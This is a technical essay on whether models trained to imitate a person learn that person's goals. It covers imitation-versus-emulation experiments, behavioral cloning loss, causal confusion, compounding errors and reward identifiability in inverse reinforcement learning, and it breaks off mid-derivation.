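Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, modeled imitation and emulation as competing calculations and tested which one predicted people's choices. Participants watched another player choose among slot machines that paid out green, blue or red tokens. Only one color was worth money at a time, and only the other player knew which. One machine was unavailable on each turn. On a third of the turns, the participants played for themselves.

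A participant can use choice imitation, which means repeating what the other player chose. In outline, a choice imitator keeps a score for each machine and updates it after each choice:

new score = old score + α × (c − old score)

Here *c* is 1 for the machine the other player chose and 0 for the rest, and α sets how quickly older choices lose influence. The imitator favors the available machine with the highest score, without needing information about what the machines pay.

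Goal emulation means working out what the other player values and then choosing accordingly. A goal emulator keeps a probability for each color and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(color | choice) ∝ P(choice | color) × P(color)

The emulator raises its estimate that a color is the valuable one if a player who wanted that color would have made the observed choice. It then picks the machine most likely to dispense a valuable token. To calculate this likelihood for each machine, it multiplies the probability that each color is valuable by the machine's chance of dispensing that color, then adds the results.

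Suppose the machines pay out as follows. The percentages are those of the study's easier rounds, and the arrangement is only an illustration.

| | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Right | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The middle machine is out of use, and the other player picks left over right. That rules out red, since a player who wanted red would have gone right. Next the left machine is out of use, and the player picks right over middle. That rules out blue, so the player must want green. The participant then chooses between left and right. A participant who repeats the player's latest choice goes right and has a 20% chance of a green token, while one who has worked out the goal goes left and has a 75% chance.

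The other player chose the right-hand machine only because the better one was unavailable, much as the adult used her head because her hands were full. With slot machines, researchers can measure this kind of constraint. An unavailable machine also changes the player's options without making the player look strange, which was the problem with the blanket.

Charpentier and colleagues ran the task with two groups of 30 people and found that imitation and emulation both helped to predict people's choices. In the first group, a model that shifted between the two predicted 76.5% of choices in people it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 71.3% for imitation alone and 68.3% for the better of two emulation-only models. The second group gave similar results.

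People relied more on emulation when each machine strongly favored one color, which made the other player's goal easy to infer. They relied more on imitation when the machines favored a color less strongly and the valuable color rarely changed. Frequent changes made the player's past choices a worse guide and pushed people toward emulation. When the machines' preferences were weak and the valuable color changed often, neither strategy predicted choices better than the other. These shifts were modest, with estimated reliance on emulation averaging 60% in the conditions that favored it most and 47% in those that favored it least.

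Charpentier and colleagues first assumed that people compare how reliable the two strategies are. A simpler account later fitted the data better, in which people emulate while they can infer the goal with some confidence and otherwise repeat the last available choice. The researchers developed this account after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. People may also differ in how they combine sources of information. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied people who could learn from their own results as well as from others. Many, though not all, shifted between these two ways of learning as the theory predicted.

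Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, compare the two strategies to ordering food abroad from a menu you can't read. You can order what the person ahead of you ordered, or work out what people in the line want and follow someone whose tastes match yours. They doubt that models built for the experiment's constrained game will apply to ordinary social life.

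The valuable token was also worth money to the participants. Like the chimpanzees with the rake, they could use what they had learned to pursue their own goals, so the game doesn't test whether people take on someone else's goal.

### Turning the designs into tests for a model

Each of these designs can be adapted to a model fine-tuned on one person's work. The adaptations below are proposals, and no one has reported running them.

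The first test uses failed attempts. Suppose the newspaper's editor always checks whether the figures in a story add up, but is bad at arithmetic. The newspaper fine-tunes a model only on stories in which the editor replaced a wrong total with another wrong total, then tests whether the model corrects a wrong total in a new story or makes another mistake. If the editor's mistakes fall above and below the right total, as the adult's stick missed the button on different sides, a model could reach the right total by averaging them. Mistakes that all err in the same direction, such as always leaving out the last item in a list, are therefore better. The newspaper would also need comparison groups like Meltzoff's: the same model before fine-tuning, a model trained on correct totals, and a model trained on stories in which the editor moved the figures around without adding them up.

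An experiment could test whether a model copies accidents by training it on files that contain equal numbers of intended and accidental changes. The editor would mark intended changes with "that's better" and accidental ones with "sorry, pasted that by mistake". A model that has learned what the editor is trying to do should reproduce only the intended changes. As with "Woops!", though, a model could do this by reacting to the apology alone. A harder version would drop the remarks and show that a change was accidental only by having the editor undo it in the next draft.

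The head-touch design can test whether a model copies habits that circumstances forced on the person. Suppose the editor has to fit news items into 40 words and often cuts "police said" to make room. Someone who cares about neutrality would be as reluctant to cut that phrase as to cut "alleged". One model trains on these edits with the word limit stated, and another trains on the same edits with no limit mentioned. Both then edit a story that can be any length. If the models account for what the editor appeared free to do, the first should keep "police said" and the second should continue to cut it.

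The first model might still have learned only to drop the attribution when a word limit is stated. It would then restore "police said" when the limit is removed, without having learned why the editor cut it. A new kind of constraint, such as a radio bulletin that has to fit into ten seconds, would help separate these possibilities. A model that has learned to cut for space should drop the attribution there too, even though no word limit is stated. The blanket experiments also suggest including the limit in many unrelated training examples, so that the mere presence of an unusual instruction doesn't change how the model edits.

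A pointless habit, such as typing two spaces after every period, is the hardest to interpret, because a model can know the goal and still copy actions that don't serve it (overimitation). A test is more informative if the habit interferes with the goal. If double spaces break the layout of the newspaper's app, a model guided by what the editor wants has a reason to drop them, if it knows about the app.

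Among existing tests of language models, the Deep Value Benchmark (described in a later section) comes closest to the child studies, because it separates a value from the surface features that usually accompany it. Robotics researchers have borrowed from those studies more directly. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots imitate, cites both the head-touch experiment and the work on overimitation. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot system that treats a demonstration as the work of a planner with limited rationality and looks for the intention that would explain it. The system's designers built in this step, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, so its success is not evidence about what fine-tuning teaches.

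### Where the comparison with infants breaks down

A child can open a tube in the middle or at the end, and the tube is the same either way, so experimenters can distinguish the action from the result. With text, the action and the result are often the same thing. When the editor changes "failed to comment" to "did not comment", the new words are both what the editor did and what the editor produced. A model that outputs them has both copied the action and reproduced the result, so comparing the two texts cannot distinguish imitation from emulation.

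In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello showed infants an adult making a toy mouse hop across a mat. If she finished by putting the mouse in a toy house, infants usually just put it in the house and skipped the hopping. If there was no house, they copied the hopping, since the movement itself was then the only goal to reproduce.

A test on text therefore needs an outcome that, like the house, is separate from the words and can be reached with different wording. In the newspaper example, the outcome might be whether readers can guess the reporter's opinion of the minister. Two quite different edits could both keep readers from guessing it, so a model could achieve the editor's goal without using the editor's wording. The problem is smaller for models that learn from recordings of someone using a computer, because the commands the person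 typed are separate from the resulting files.

The model has also read the work of millions of other people, including many editors who corrected totals. Meltzoff could give infants objects they had never seen, and children without a useful demonstration performed the intended act in less than a quarter of trials. If a language model corrects totals 80% of the time before it sees any of this editor's work, a score of 80% afterwards is no evidence that it learned anything from the editor. Experiments therefore need to compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning. It also helps to choose a person with an unusual aim, such as an editor who wants every sentence to be short enough to read aloud in one breath. Few other editors share that aim, so a model that pursues it in new ways is more likely to have learned it from this editor.

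Models are easier to test than infants in one respect, because researchers can train many copies of a model on slightly different versions of the same person's work and test each copy thousands of times. An infant can be tested with an object only once before experience changes what they do, and the head-touch question has remained unsettled for two decades because studies tested small groups of infants.

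But the infants saw each act only three times, and nobody corrected them for doing something else. An infant who lit the lamp by hand got the same light. When a model is trained on the editor's wrong totals, producing the right total raises its loss, even though the editor wanted the right total.

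## What behavioral cloning rewards a model for learning

Behavioral cloning trains a model to give the output that a person gave in the same situation. The training loss doesn't measure whether the model serves the person's goal. Training therefore favors learning the goal only to the extent that the goal helps the model predict what the person did.

### The loss, step by step

Let *x* be a reporter's draft and *y* the version that the editor sent to print. The model gives this version a probability, *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). The loss on this example is −ln *p*(*y* | *x*), which is zero when the probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

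To see what that average measures, let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the editor would turn draft *x* into version *y*. This is usually less than 1, because the editor might handle the same draft differently on another day. For any example,

−ln *p*(*y* | *x*) = −ln *q*(*y* | *x*) + ln [*q*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]

When both sides are averaged over the training drafts and the versions the editor would produce, the term −ln *q* becomes the editor's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the editor is and doesn't depend on the model. The remaining term becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the editor's probabilities and the model's, which is zero if the two match on those drafts and positive otherwise. Lowering the loss therefore means bringing the model's probabilities closer to the editor's. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point this out for supervised fine-tuning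 in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

The best possible model therefore copies the editor's mistakes at the rate the editor makes them. If the editor gets one total in ten wrong, the loss is lowest when the model gives wrong totals a probability of 10%. Zeng and colleagues note that this form of the divergence pushes a model to cover everything the person does. Swapping the two distributions, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do, pushes the model to concentrate on part of what the person does. That can be better for a developer who wants to copy only some aspects of the demonstrations.

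The average loss also covers only the drafts in the training files. If those files contain no obituaries, two models that edit obituaries in opposite ways can have the same loss. How each model edits an obituary then depends on its pretraining, its design and the side effects of training on political stories.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between copying behavior and learning goals with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned robot learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and it may fail at one the expert never visited. A robot that inferred the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs could plan a route anywhere. But the expert's routes record only the turns. Inferring the preference behind them is the task of inverse reinforcement learning,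 where the data also contain no rewards (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*).

### How much a goal is worth compared with style

Suppose neutrality and brevity call for different edits in 2% of the newspaper's examples, and the editor always picks the neutral one. In those cases, a model that has learned neutrality gives the editor's choice a probability of 0.95, while an otherwise identical model that has learned brevity gives it 0.05.

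Whenever the goals conflict, the brevity model's loss is higher by

ln 0.95 − ln 0.05 = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 nats

Loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Conflicts occur in 2% of examples, so having the wrong goal raises the loss by an average of 0.02 × 2.94, or about 0.06 nats, per example.

Now suppose that learning the editor's punctuation, favorite verbs and sentence rhythm raises the probability of each token by about 1%, a gain of 0.01 nats per token. That adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token story, about 34 times as much as the gain from learning the right goal. A model with the editor's style and the wrong goal would achieve 97% of the available improvement.

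The figures are made up, but the imbalance is realistic, because style affects nearly every token and a goal may affect only a few. Training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, so a model will probably learn much of the style early and may learn little else in a short run. The order isn't certain, because some changes are easier to learn than others. If the pretrained model already represents neutral editing well, a small adjustment might be enough to produce it.

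The calculation doesn't show that the best model has the wrong goal, because the two gains add together. A model that has learned the style can still gain the 0.06 nats by learning the goal. Over many stories, that gain also adds up to strong evidence. A set of 1,000 stories would contain 20 conflicts, and the editor's choices in them are 19²⁰ (more than 10²⁵) times as probable under the neutrality model as under the brevity model, which is enough to decide between them if they are the only two candidates.

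But the model could also lower the loss on those 20 stories by memorizing them, or by learning a narrow exception such as replacing "failed to comment" wherever it appears. And if the goals never conflict in the training files, as in the newspaper's original stories, learning the wrong one doesn't increase the loss.

### Learning from the wrong cue

A model can also predict what someone does from things that played no part in the person's decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from pictures of the road and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the model can achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. When the model drives, it brakes badly because the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking. An identical model that can't see the dashboard has to learn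 when to brake from the pedestrians on the road, and it drives well.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulated control tasks and Atari games by letting some models see the previous action, such as a number in the corner of the screen. All the models predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert better and played worse.

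They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A model given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

The newspaper could have the same problem if its computer system stamps a file "trimmed" after the editor cuts something and the stamp ends up in the training drafts. A model that cuts only stamped drafts would do very well on held-out files from the archive, but it would leave new stories uncut because they don't have the stamp yet.

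De Haan and colleagues propose intervening as a remedy. An experimenter can switch the brake light on or off and see whether the driver's behavior changes, or show the editor the same draft with and without the stamp. The researchers train a model that can use different sets of cues, then ask the expert about situations where those sets lead to different actions. If the expert isn't available, they run the model with different sets and compare the scores.

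Later researchers found many more cases, but no general fix. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses models that repeat their previous action, and offers a fix that doesn't require acting in the environment. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other examples, including driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It reports that each problem has needed its own fix or expensive questioning of the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. It also notes that researchers disagree about the cause, and that some blame the change in situations a model meets once it starts acting for itself.

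A model can have the same problem when it learns what someone prefers instead of what they do. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which models that learned a reward function from human comparisons also relied on the wrong cues, even with many comparisons.

Even a model that learns the right cue may not learn the goal. For example, a model that learns from a driver to brake for pedestrians may not learn that the driver wants to avoid hurting anyone, so it may not brake for a person lying in the road.

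### Small errors that add up

During training, a language model predicts each token from the editor's earlier tokens, but when it writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. After one odd choice, the model may have to continue a text unlike any the editor wrote, which makes another odd choice more likely. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this problem back to 1988, when imitation learning was new.

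Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with the example of a learner that never recovers from its first mistake. If such a learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step, it will average about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A learner that recovers immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps, respectively.

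Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts on its own, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer adds these answers to the training data. In the newsroom, the editor would mark up the model's drafts as well as the reporters'. This could also help the model learn the editor's goals, because its mistakes might produce situations where brevity and neutrality conflict.

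Recent work suggests that the problem is less serious for text than the 2010 result implied. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that when cloning uses the logarithmic loss that language models use, the shortfall in performance need grow only in proportion to the length of the task. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the model can represent the expert's behavior, and the model uses the same parameters at every step. Their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with the theory, and those on text generation mostly did. When the expert's behavior varies, as a real editor's does, the shortfall can unavoidably grow with the square of the length unless mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that errors can grow exponentially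 for robots, which choose among continuous movements, but not for models that choose among discrete tokens.

Foster and colleagues measure performance by a reward function that the learner never sees, and their guarantee holds whatever that function is. So on stories like those in training, a model that closely copies the editor will produce work about as neutral and as short as the editor's, whether the editor was aiming for neutrality or brevity.

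### The argument that prediction brings goals

Many people nevertheless expect a good enough predictor to learn goals. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person's goals cause what they write and choose.
2. The best possible predictor of those outputs must encode their causes.
3. Fine-tuning brings a model close to the best possible predictor.
4. A model that encodes a goal will act on it.

People also act from habit and make mistakes, so their outputs don't always reflect their goals. And a model might encode a goal without pursuing it. Later sections examine both difficulties. The middle two premises depend on what training does.

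*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the strongest case that language models learn about writers' goals. Writers form intentions from their beliefs and desires, and write to carry out those intentions. A language model is trained only on the text, but inferring what a writer believes and wants helps it predict what comes next, much as tracking characters' aims helps it continue a story. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of these beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

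Andreas trained a small neural network on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Nothing in the articles identified the author, but a simple classifier could tell the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type, 89% of the statements it wrote fit that type.

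Models trained on real text provide similar evidence. Andreas describes a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was positive or negative. Researchers could change the tone of the model's reviews by fixing that unit's value. In another study, the share of true answers to misleading questions rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful. The prompt contained no information about the questions, so the models must already have learned some true answers that they weren't giving.

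Unlike a dataset from one person, Andreas's encyclopedia has several types of author, so the network predicts better if it can identify which type is writing. If every author had believed the same statements, the network could have learned those statements without representing anything about who believed them. The editor's goal is likewise the same in every file, so the model has no differences in goals to track during fine-tuning.

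A pretrained model may already represent the aims of many different editors. Moving it toward neutrality may then take only a small change that improves its predictions on many kinds of sentence at once, which could be easier than learning separate rules for adjectives, verbs and headlines. Andreas similarly changed what a network wrote by setting its starting state. This explanation is plausible for common aims like neutrality, but weaker for a person with unusual aims, because the pretrained model may represent nothing close to them.

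### Does the best predictor have to encode the goal?

The mathematics supports a limited version of this claim. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) derives what a model's internal summary of a sequence must contain for the model to predict the next item as well as possible. If the sequence comes from one of several possible sources, the summary need only contain the probability of each source, given the sequence so far. If the sources are editors with different goals, these are in effect the probabilities of the goals. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that language models form internal states of roughly this kind when they read sequences generated by a process with hidden states.

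However, a predictor needs to distinguish two goals only where they lead to different predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the information needed to predict the next token from the information needed to predict everything that follows, and ordinary training directly requires only the information for the next token. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor's final internal state, just before the output, can lack the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence. The proof covers only that state, so the missing information could still be elsewhere in the model.

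*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer reason for doubt. The researchers trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, all produced by gravity, until it could accurately predict orbits in solar systems it had never seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's laws. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems they tested. In a similar test, models trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move, rather than by where the pieces were.

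*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. With these changes, models given a long stretch of an orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, while models given only the last few positions represented the forces.

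So a model can learn the underlying cause, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. An ellipse is enough to predict a planet's path, but not the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines. Similarly, "delete adjectives" is enough to predict the editor's work on the original political stories. The orbit models were small and trained only on orbits, whereas a language model's pretraining data includes a great deal of text about why editors edit. That makes the language model more likely to learn the editor's goal, but this advantage comes mostly from pretraining, not from the fine-tuning loss.

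To predict the editor perfectly in every possible situation, a model would still have to distinguish neutrality from brevity, because the two goals call for different edits in some cases. The newspaper's files cover only some of the possible situations.

### Does fine-tuning get close to the best predictor?

In theory, fine-tuning finds the closest match to the person's behavior that the model can represent, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes as a projection. Zeng and colleagues point out that in practice nobody can find this match exactly for models like these, and they know of no studies of how the remaining error affects performance.

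The newspaper also has a limited number of files. With 1,000 stories, a model could reach the lowest training loss by memorizing 1,000 edits, but this would do little to help it predict the edits to the next story. Developers usually stop training well before that point because they want a model that predicts new work well. They can check this only on held-out stories, which tend to be the same kind as the training stories.

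One partial test of how well a model predicts is to compare its entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, with its average loss on the training data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that the two should be equal when training has converged. In OLMo 2, a family of open models, they track each other both before and after fine-tuning. This suggests that the models' confidence is about right, but it doesn't show that they are close to the best predictor. A model that ignored the draft and produced words at the editor's overall frequencies would also pass, since its entropy would equal its loss.

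A model may predict almost as well as the best predictor and still have the wrong goal. In the earlier example, the brevity model's loss is only 0.06 nats per story higher than the neutrality model's, while fine-tuning can reduce the loss by more than 2 nats. The argument holds only if fine-tuning closes that last gap, and does so by teaching the model the goal rather than by having it memorize the 20 stories that reveal it. A developer who looks only at the average loss could easily miss the difference. Measuring the loss separately on new stories where the two goals conflict would reveal it, because the gap on those stories is 2.94 nats.

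## Recovering goals from demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning

Cloning learns a person's reasons only when they help predict behavior, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to estimate them directly. IRL searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, that would explain what the person did. IRL methods usually assume that researchers know how a person turns rewards into choices. This assumption is doubtful because people make mistakes, but even when it is correct, a person's behavior may fit more than one goal.

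### From optimal choice to soft choice

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats a person as moving through an environment of states, such as road junctions, by taking actions, such as turns. Transition probabilities describe where each action leads. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the person's policy and infers a reward function from it.

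Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000, though engineers had posed a similar problem in the 1960s. Rawat and Rust recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Ng and Russell expected a reward function to describe behavior more compactly than a policy does. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally, but far too many reward functions fit the person's behavior under that assumption. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give an extreme case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). If every action earns the same reward, every action is optimal, so that reward function fits anything a person might do.

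Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior scored higher than the alternatives by a margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations seldom score so clearly above the alternatives, because people act inconsistently and sometimes badly, and they care about things that researchers haven't measured.

Ziebart and colleagues' alternative, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

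*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)]

*V*(*s*) = λ ln Σₐ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ)

π(*a* | *s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/λ)

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as usual afterward, and *V* is the value of being in the state before choosing. E averages over the states *s*′ that the action might lead to. The last line gives the probability of each action under what researchers call soft-optimal choice. The number λ sets how random the choices are, and as it approaches zero, the person almost always takes the best option. If λ is 1 and two options have *Q* values of 10 and 8, the person takes the better one about 88% of the time.

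The method's name comes from one way of justifying these formulas. The method picks the most random of all the policies that match certain averages in the person's behavior, to avoid assuming patterns that the data don't show. Economists derived the same formulas by assuming that people always take the best option, but that their rewards include passing influences an observer can't see. Kang proves that the two accounts give the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices can distinguish them. If the newspaper's editor cuts a certain kind of adjective 88% of the time, the editor may be a little erratic, or may have had a good reason for every decision, with the reasons missing from the files.

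### One algorithm, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a driver weighs minutes, hills and left turns. The researcher assumes that the reward for each stretch of road is a weighted sum of these three features, with unknown weights θ. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the maximum-entropy algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work backward from the destination, using the formulas above to calculate *V*, *Q* and the probability of each turn.
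3. Work forward from the starting point, using those probabilities to calculate how many minutes, hills and left turns a driver with these weights would accumulate on average.
4. Subtract these averages from the real driver's averages, multiply the differences by a small step size, and add the results to the weights.
5. Repeat until the averages match.

If the real driver's routes average one hill and the simulated routes average three, step 4 lowers the weight on hills, and the next simulated routes include fewer of them.

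Like cloning, maximum-entropy IRL maximizes the probability of the driver's recorded choices, but its predictions have to come from planning with a reward, which here has only three weights. Three weights can't store a separate habit for every junction in a city, so weights that fit all the routes probably reflect something the driver cares about. If the researcher allowed a separate reward for every turn at every junction, the rewards could fit the routes by storing those habits instead.

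The classic algorithm also needs a list of states short enough to work with and a correct account of where each action leads. A road map provides both, but they are hard to work out for a newsroom.

### Valuing the means or the end

Even a researcher who knows the person's policy and environment exactly can't work out a unique reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal person with policy π could have any reward of the form

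*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

where *v* can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Researchers call such a function a potential. The problem is partly one of counting. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The ten that remain are the values of *v*, and more demonstrations in the same environment won't reveal them.

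In a small example without discounting, a person starts at A. The action "go" leads to B and then to the end, while "detour" ends the trip at once.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" from A | 0 | 5 |
| Step from B to the end | 10 | 5 |
| "Detour" from A | 8 | 8 |

The route through B earns 10 in total under either reward, and the detour earns 8. With λ at 1, both rewards predict that the person will choose "go" 88% of the time. Their predictions also match after some changes. If someone adds a charge of 3 for "go", the route through B drops to 7, and both rewards predict that the person will now favor the detour.

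Suppose the road changes so that "go" leaves the agent at A. The true reward for looping is zero, so an agent has to take the detour to get any reward. But the learned reward gives 5 for every loop, so an agent that plans with it will get 50 from ten loops and has no reason to leave.

The learned reward gives 5 points less for arriving at the end and 5 points more for setting off toward B. This does no harm as long as setting off toward B always leads there. According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because a person's choices reflect both the immediate reward and the prospects each choice opens up, and an observer can't separate the two from the choices alone.

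Demonstrations from a single environment may not reveal which part of the behavior is the goal and which is only the means. For example, an editor who phones a source to check every quotation might care only about accuracy, or might partly value the call itself. The phone records fit both explanations. If reporters start handing in recordings of their interviews, an editor who cares only about accuracy will stop phoning, but a model whose learned reward gives credit for the calls may continue.

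### Watching the person in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues also prove that a person's policies in two environments can together determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, if the same reward drives the person's choices in both and the environments differ enough in where actions lead. The two policies can also come from two people who want the same things but discount the future differently.

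It is not always obvious what counts as different enough. Suppose a shortcut opens in the example, so that "go" leads from A straight to the end. Under the true reward, "go" earns 0 and the detour earns 8, so the person would choose "go" about once in 3,000 trips. Under the learned reward, "go" earns 5, and the person would choose it about once in 21 trips. A hundred trips without a "go" would therefore make the learned reward implausible.

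But rewards of 5 for "go", 10 for the step from B and 13 for the detour would fit both environments. Nobody in either environment comes back to A, so adding 5 to both options there doesn't change any choice. An agent that planned with these rewards would still loop forever if "go" left it at A. The researcher would also need to watch the person somewhere that allows a return to A.

With limited data, environments that differ only slightly can also give unreliable results, because small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. But a researcher may not need the exact reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof by Rolland and colleagues that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments will work in new ones, even if the demonstrations don't fully identify the true reward.

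The head-touch experiments with infants relied on a similar idea, as would comparing the editor's work with and without a word limit. But the method assumes that the person's goals stay the same, and an editor who moves to radio may start to care about how a sentence sounds.

When researchers have only one environment, they can instead assume that they know part of the reward. Economists often assume that doing nothing, or leaving, is worth zero. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction that treated the option to stop reading this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the approach to cases where researchers know only the average reward across the actions in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if one of these assumptions is wrong, the recovered reward can fit the behavior perfectly and still mispredict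 what the person will do after a change.

### Choosing when several rewards still fit

Most IRL methods pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and then plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering every reward that fits and choosing the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest.

In the looping example, suppose that the detour gives a reward of 8, that "go" could give anything from −10 to 10, and that the step from B makes up the difference so that the longer route still totals 10. The agent can loop up to ten times before it takes the detour. It could miss out on as much as 100 by never looping, or lose as much as 100 by looping ten times. Looping five times limits the loss to 50 either way, so the cautious plan is to loop five times, even though the person's true reward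 gives no reason to loop.

Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for a given use. It is 50 for this use, but it would be zero for predicting the effect of a charge on "go", because every reward in the set leads to the same prediction. The concept is also useful for thinking about fine-tuning data, since a person's files may be enough for one job and nearly useless for another.

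*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that planning for the worst case can be too conservative. It instead looks for the plan that does best on average across the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and shows that an agent can find this plan by planning with the average of those rewards. In the example, the average reward for "go" is 0, which is correct only because the range happened to be centered on the true value. A range from −5 to 15 would give an average of 5, and the agent would loop. The paper also finds that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, which seems neutral, favors some policies over others before any data arrive.

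Simplicity is another possible criterion. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for rewards that change as rarely as possible over time or depend on as few features as possible. In their tests on small grid worlds, these rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. But people's goals aren't always simple. In the A and B example, the true reward uses three different numbers, while the mistaken one uses two.

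These methods help an agent act sensibly when it doesn't know which reward is right. They can't recover what the person wanted, because the demonstrations don't contain that information.

### The reward implicit in a next-token model

A language model fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only thing an action does is add that token to the text. If λ and γ are both 1 and *v* is zero everywhere, Cao and colleagues' formula becomes

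*r*(text so far, next token) = ln *p*(next token | text so far)

An agent that made soft-optimal choices with this reward would reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the general result that cloning already solves the maximum-entropy IRL problem if nothing else restricts the reward. It also proves that this implicit reward is good enough for comparing policies while the environment stays the same, because the difference in value between any two policies is the same as under the true reward.

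So anyone who clones the newspaper's editor also gets a reward function without extra work. But this doesn't show that the model has learned the editor's goal, because every policy that gives each option some probability has an implicit reward, including a model that only deletes adjectives and one that picks words at random. The reward also counts the editor's slips as mild preferences, since it gives some credit to anything the editor sometimes does.

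The reading leaves other things undetermined as well. Adding up the rewards for all the tokens in an edited version *y* of a draft *x* gives

total reward = ln *p*(*y* | *x*) + *v*(*x*)

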